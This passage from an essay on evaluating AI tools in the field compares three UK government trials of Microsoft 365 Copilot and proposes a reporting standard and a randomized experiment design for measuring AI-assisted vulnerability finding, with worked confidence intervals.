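
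### Three evaluations of Microsoft 365 Copilot

British government departments have published three evaluations of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for Word, Outlook and other office programs. The trials began in autumn 2024, so they are poor evidence about current tools. They are still useful for comparing methods, because three teams studied the same product in different ways.

The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covers 20,000 licenses at 12 public bodies. It had no comparison group, and users estimated their own time savings by choosing from ranges such as "more than an hour" a day. The evaluators took the middle of each range, counted the top one as 60 minutes, and got an average saving of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year.

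Only 7,115 people answered the survey, and they were unusually keen users. Just 2% of them had never used Copilot, while about 20% of license holders were inactive in a typical month. If everyone who didn't answer saved nothing, the average would be

26 × 7,115 / 20,000 ≈ 9 minutes a day

That assumption is too pessimistic, but even if every answer was accurate, the true average for all license holders is probably between 9 and 26 minutes.

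The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP, 2026) surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 staff without a license, and wrote its analysis plan before collecting data. It estimated that Copilot saved 10 minutes a day before any adjustment, 11 after adjusting for things like grade, age and type of job, and 19 after also adjusting for interest in AI.

The last adjustment raised the estimate, although one would expect it to do the opposite, since enthusiasts may exaggerate. DWP suggests that people who are keen on AI may spend longer on these tasks without Copilot, which would hide part of its benefit. That is possible, but the department measured interest in AI several months into the trial, when using Copilot could already have changed it. Half of users remembered being extremely interested in getting a license, while 77% were extremely interested in keeping it. Adjusting for something the treatment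 has changed can bias an estimate in either direction. A short survey of interest in AI before the trial would have avoided this problem.

The 19-minute figure is also hard to interpret. It matches the average of the separate estimates for eight tasks, which range from 9 minutes a day for summarizing meetings to 26 for searching for information. Those estimates add up to 155 minutes a day, yet only 30% of users said they saved more than an hour. Either the eight tasks overlap a great deal or at least one of the measures is very inaccurate.

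The Department for Business and Trade checked self-reports against observed work in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). In the main part of the study, 300 license holders kept a diary of each task they used Copilot for. The evaluators also watched six people with Copilot and five without it do the same short tasks, and an analyst scored the results without knowing who had used Copilot.

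| Task | Saving per task, from diaries | Observed time with Copilot | Observed time without | Accuracy with Copilot (out of 5) | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis in Excel | 36 minutes | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Presentations | 0 minutes | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Summarizing reports | 48 minutes | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 12 minutes | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |

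Both methods showed that Copilot helped people summarize reports. For Excel, diary keepers reported a large time saving, but the observed users were slower and less accurate. People made presentations much faster with Copilot, but the presentations were worse, so measuring only time would have been misleading. The Department for Business and Trade acknowledges that, with only five or six people in each group, differences in skill could explain any of these results.

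The diary figures in the table include a correction that few other reports make. If someone did a task only because they had Copilot, or didn't use its output, the evaluators counted all the time spent as a loss. This lowered the average saving for data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6, and turned a saving of 1.5 hours for generating images into a loss of half an hour. The correction understates the benefit when the extra task was worth doing. But without it, the savings include hours that nobody would have spent, such as the 20 hours for a dashboard that nobody would have built by hand.

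The evaluators found no robust evidence that the time savings improved productivity. This is only weak evidence against an improvement, because measuring productivity wasn't a key aim and they collected little data on it. At DWP, 89% of users who answered a question about their saved time said they spent it on other work, but nobody measured its output. Chan and colleagues rate staff surveys as highly feasible for AI companies, most of which can already run them, so self-reports will probably remain common. Observing even a few dozen tasks would make these reports much more informative.

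### A standard for field reports on AI

The following standard draws on these rules and on the problems in the cases so far. It is written for vulnerability finding, but most of it also applies to code, support tickets and other work that organizations count.

1. The organization states its claim in advance, including the outcome and the months it will report. Otherwise it can choose the best month afterward, as Microsoft could have done with its patches.
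2. Definitions stay fixed, and a dated log records any change. Mozilla's switch to one entry per bug changed its totals without changing the browser. When a rule has to change, staff can count one month under both versions so that readers can convert between them.
3. The report includes at least a year of earlier monthly data. This helps readers spot an existing trend or regression to the mean. Two years would be better, because a single year can't separate a seasonal pattern from a trend.
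4. It gives staff hours and computing costs for both periods. Without them, nobody can distinguish a better tool from a more thorough search. It should also mention any work that the staff postponed.
5. It counts items at every stage: findings produced, checked, judged real, accepted, fixed and still waiting. The final total alone can reflect a cleared backlog or a lack of triage capacity.
6. The staff remove duplicates, including bugs that someone else had already reported. Recording the date of the first report from anyone would also show how much earlier the AI system found each bug.
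7. The people who judge severity don't know which tool found the bug. They might be generous to an expensive new model, or hard on it if they are tired of bad AI reports.
8. The design has a comparison group or a staged rollout. Logs only help with influences that somebody thought to record, while a good comparison group also experiences the others.
9. The organization reports later months, ideally at least six. The first search of old code benefits from a backlog of bugs, and coding gains can fade or grow over time.
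10. It lists all participants, including those with no gain. If it can't name some of them, it at least gives their number.
11. Someone outside the organization audits the results, with a random sample of findings and access to the calculations. This is worthwhile even if nobody suspects dishonesty. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites research that found non-trivial coding errors in about a quarter of articles, in fields that require authors to share data and code.

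Weaker claims need fewer of these items. To show that an AI system can find serious flaws, a company only needs confirmed examples that outsiders can check. To show that the system beats older tools, it also needs comparable budgets, the same rules for duplicates and blind severity ratings. A claim about the organization's output needs nearly the whole list. A claim about final outcomes also requires the organization to measure one, such as successful attacks on its users.

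### An experiment with 120 code modules

Suppose a software company wants to compare a new model with an older model and with its old tools, such as fuzzers. It picks 120 code modules of similar size, age and purpose, and randomly assigns 40 to each of the three search methods.

Each method gets the same computing budget and the same staff hours for setup and checking. The company puts all findings into one format, removes the tool names, and shuffles the findings. Engineers then check every finding by the same rules. If they didn't have time to check them all, they would have to check a random sample from each method. Otherwise, the method whose findings they read first would have an advantage.

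| Method | Modules | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Average per module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tools | 40 | 20 | 0.50 |
| Older model | 40 | 30 | 0.75 |
| New model | 40 | 90 | 2.25 |

The new model found three times as many vulnerabilities as the older one. If each find is independent of the others, the uncertainty depends only on the two counts:

ratio = 90 / 30 = 3
standard error of ln(ratio) = √(1/30 + 1/90) ≈ 0.21
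95% interval = 3 / e^(1.96 × 0.21) to 3 × e^(1.96 × 0.21) ≈ 2.0 to 4.5

The new model is clearly better than the older one on code like this, though the advantage could be anywhere from about twofold to more than fourfold. The older model's estimated advantage over the old tools is a ratio of 1.5, but the interval runs from about 0.85 to 2.6, so the older model might be no better than the old tools.

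### Why clustered bugs widen the interval

Real finds aren't independent, because a programmer may copy the same mistake into a dozen functions, and one badly written module can contain more flaws than ten good ones. Suppose 40 of the new model's 90 finds came from a single module. Without it, the new model found 50 in 39 modules, and the ratio drops from 3 to about 1.7. A different random assignment might have given that module to the older model and produced very different results.

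A simple correction compares the spread of the counts with their average. If finds are independent, the variance of the number per module is about equal to the mean. Let φ be the variance divided by the mean. The standard error then grows by a factor of √φ:

| φ | Standard error of ln(ratio) | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent finds) | 0.21 | 2.0 to 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 1.5 to 6.1 |
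| 7 | 0.56 | 1.0 to 9.0 |

If the finds cluster strongly enough, the same counts of 90 and 30 are compatible with no difference between the models. The company can estimate φ from its own results. It can also count root causes instead of bugs, so that a mistake copied into 12 functions counts once.

A shuffling test avoids the formula. A computer takes the 80 modules that the two models searched and randomly reassigns the labels "older" and "new" thousands of times, keeping each module's bugs together. If these shuffles rarely produce a ratio of 3 or more, chance is a poor explanation for the result.

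The company should also work out beforehand how large a difference the experiment can detect. If the finds are independent and the older model produces 30, the experiment would have close to a 90% chance of detecting a true doubling, but only about a 40% chance of detecting a 50% improvement. Clustering among the finds lowers both chances. If a 50% improvement would justify switching models, 120 modules are too few.

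### What the experiment can't measure

If the company only wants to compare search tools, it can run all three methods on frozen copies of all 120 modules. Differences between modules then largely cancel out, and the overlap between the methods' findings gives a rough idea of how many bugs all three missed. Assigning each module to one method takes about a third as much work and lets the company follow each method's findings through to a released fix, so it can compare measures such as staff hours per fix.

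Neither version measures the uplift for the whole company. In practice, people may use a cheap, automatic tool far more often, and equal budgets remove that advantage. The company may also have too few engineers to fix everything the tool finds. At 2.25 per module, the new model would find about 270 vulnerabilities in all 120 modules, compared with 60 for the old tools. If the engineers can fix only 100 in that period, switching to the new model adds 40 fixes, even though it finds 210 more vulnerabilities.

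The modules must also be reasonably separate. If many of them use the same faulty library, the first report of the fault may lead engineers to fix it everywhere, which removes bugs the other methods could have found. Modules that share a lot of code should therefore go to the same method as a group.

### How the main cases compare

The next table lists the most important gaps in each case and grades the evidence for each of the four claims. The grades reflect the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect. For coding, the final outcome is better software or faster research.

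| Case and result | Main gaps | Can do the task | Beats earlier tools | Changed output | Improved final outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox: 423 fixes in a month | Staff hours, computing cost, comparison group | Strong | Some | Fairly strong | None |
| Glasswing: "several" partners over ten times faster | Baselines, severity rules, partners with no gain | Fairly strong | Weak | Some | None |
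| Open-source ledger: 629 patches | Comparison group, staff hours, bugs that others would have found | Strong | None | Some | None |
| curl: 81 confirmed vulnerabilities by mid-November | Tools used, staff hours, fixed reporting threshold | Strong | Weak | Some | None |
| Anthropic: eightfold rise in code per engineer | Comparison group, computing cost, value of the code | Strong | Weak | Some | Weak |
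| Company with doubling target: 14% to 42% more pull requests from AI | Random assignment, model versions, long-term quality | Strong | None | Fairly strong | Weak |
| METR's first trial: tasks took 19% longer | Small sample, one kind of developer | Not tested | Not tested | Strong for these developers | None |
| METR's fixed-task pilot: 1.8 times as fast as with an older model | A single task, no group without AI | Not tested | Fairly strong for this task | Not tested | None |

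Staff time is the most common omission in the four vulnerability cases. None reports staff hours for both periods, although these would be among the easier figures to provide. Mozilla could also report how many findings its engineers rejected, and Anthropic could report how many Glasswing partners saw no improvement, without revealing any vulnerabilities.

The ledger and curl's records have attracted more criticism than many vaguer reports, partly because they contain enough detail to criticize. Garrity could count withdrawn findings only because Anthropic publishes them. If readers trust a single impressive number more than a detailed record that includes some failures, companies have a reason to publish less.

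### Cost and speed

Much of the list consists of records that companies already keep, which weakens the obvious objection that the standard costs too much. Bug trackers date every report, and cloud bills show computing costs. HM Treasury also asks for evaluations in proportion to what is at stake, so a small company could reasonably publish only Wilder and Zhou's minimum (the earlier trend and changes in what it measured) and make a more modest claim.

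For a large company, an evaluation costs little compared with the tools. At the company with the doubling target, Claude Code cost $856 per developer per month by April 2026. For 500 developers, that would be about $5 million a year. Spending 1% of that, about $50,000, to measure how much the tool helps seems easy to justify.

A harder objection is that the model may be obsolete before the study ends. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites interviews in which practitioners name rapidly changing models as one of their main problems. The module experiment avoids much of this problem because it could take only a few weeks. The company can also hold back some modules and use them to compare the next model with the current one.

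An organization can multiply the ratios from successive tests, but the combined ratio is less precise. If the next model is also three times as good as the one before it, the combined ratio is 9, with an interval of about 5 to 16 even if finds are independent. Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the held-back modules still contain similar bugs, which is less likely if outsiders have been searching them in the meantime.

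Some results will still be useful for planning when the next model arrives, such as the number of findings that engineers can check in a month and the share that the maintainers accept. The UK government recommends repeating evaluations as a system changes and being open about how long each result is likely to hold.

### Security embargoes

A company can't publish the details of flaws that it hasn't fixed, but it can immediately publish totals, hours and the number of participants. For the rest, it can use sealed registration, which means publishing a hash of its plan before the study so that it can't change the plan later without detection. Anthropic publishes hashes of individual findings in the same way.

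A hash alone doesn't prevent selective reporting, because the company could publish hashes of ten plans and reveal only the one that suits the results. It should deposit the plan with an outside body that publishes how many plans it holds and when each is due to be revealed. An auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement can check the findings in the meantime.

The company should also set the release date in advance. British government departments have 12 weeks to publish a finished evaluation. That is close to the 90 days that people who find software vulnerabilities conventionally give maintainers before disclosing them, so most software companies could probably meet a similar deadline. If some material has to stay secret for longer, HM Treasury advises keeping exact copies and clear documentation so that people with access can reproduce the results later.

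### Withholding a useful defense

The most serious objection to a comparison group is that it may leave people unprotected. In the module experiment, the new model would probably have found about 180 vulnerabilities in the 80 modules it didn't search, where the other two methods found 50. Roughly 130 vulnerabilities therefore stay open until the company searches those modules again, and attackers may be using the same models to look for them.

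The actual delay may be much shorter than this suggests. Suppose the engineers can fix 70 vulnerabilities a month. The 140 from the experiment will already keep them busy for two months, so finding another 130 on the first day wouldn't lead to more fixes in that time. But it would let them start with the worst of all 270. The company can reduce the delay in fixing the worst ones by searching its most exposed code with the new model first and randomizing only the rest. The result then applies only to the less exposed code.

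A staged rollout gives everyone the new system by the end. The company might divide the 120 modules into four groups of 30 and move one randomly chosen group to the new model each month, using the groups still waiting as the comparison. Evaluators call this a stepped-wedge trial. If the company couldn't have searched all the modules at once anyway, randomizing the order doesn't lengthen the average wait.

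For tools that people use directly, randomizing encouragement avoids withholding anything. Everyone gets access, but a random half also gets training. Suppose the training raises the share of people who use the tool from 40% to 70%, and raises average output by 6%. If training affects output only by getting more people to use the tool, the formula for the effect of access, rearranged, gives the tool's effect on those extra users:

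6% / (0.70 − 0.40) = 20%

That assumption fails if the training also makes existing users better at their jobs. The method also needs a large sample because most people's behavior doesn't change.

Random assignment is wrong when the benefit is already clear and the company could give it to everyone immediately. If attackers are actively exploiting a kind of flaw that the new model finds reliably, the company should search all of its code and accept a less certain estimate. It can still collect the logs, hours and stage-by-stage counts, since doing so doesn't require anyone to wait.
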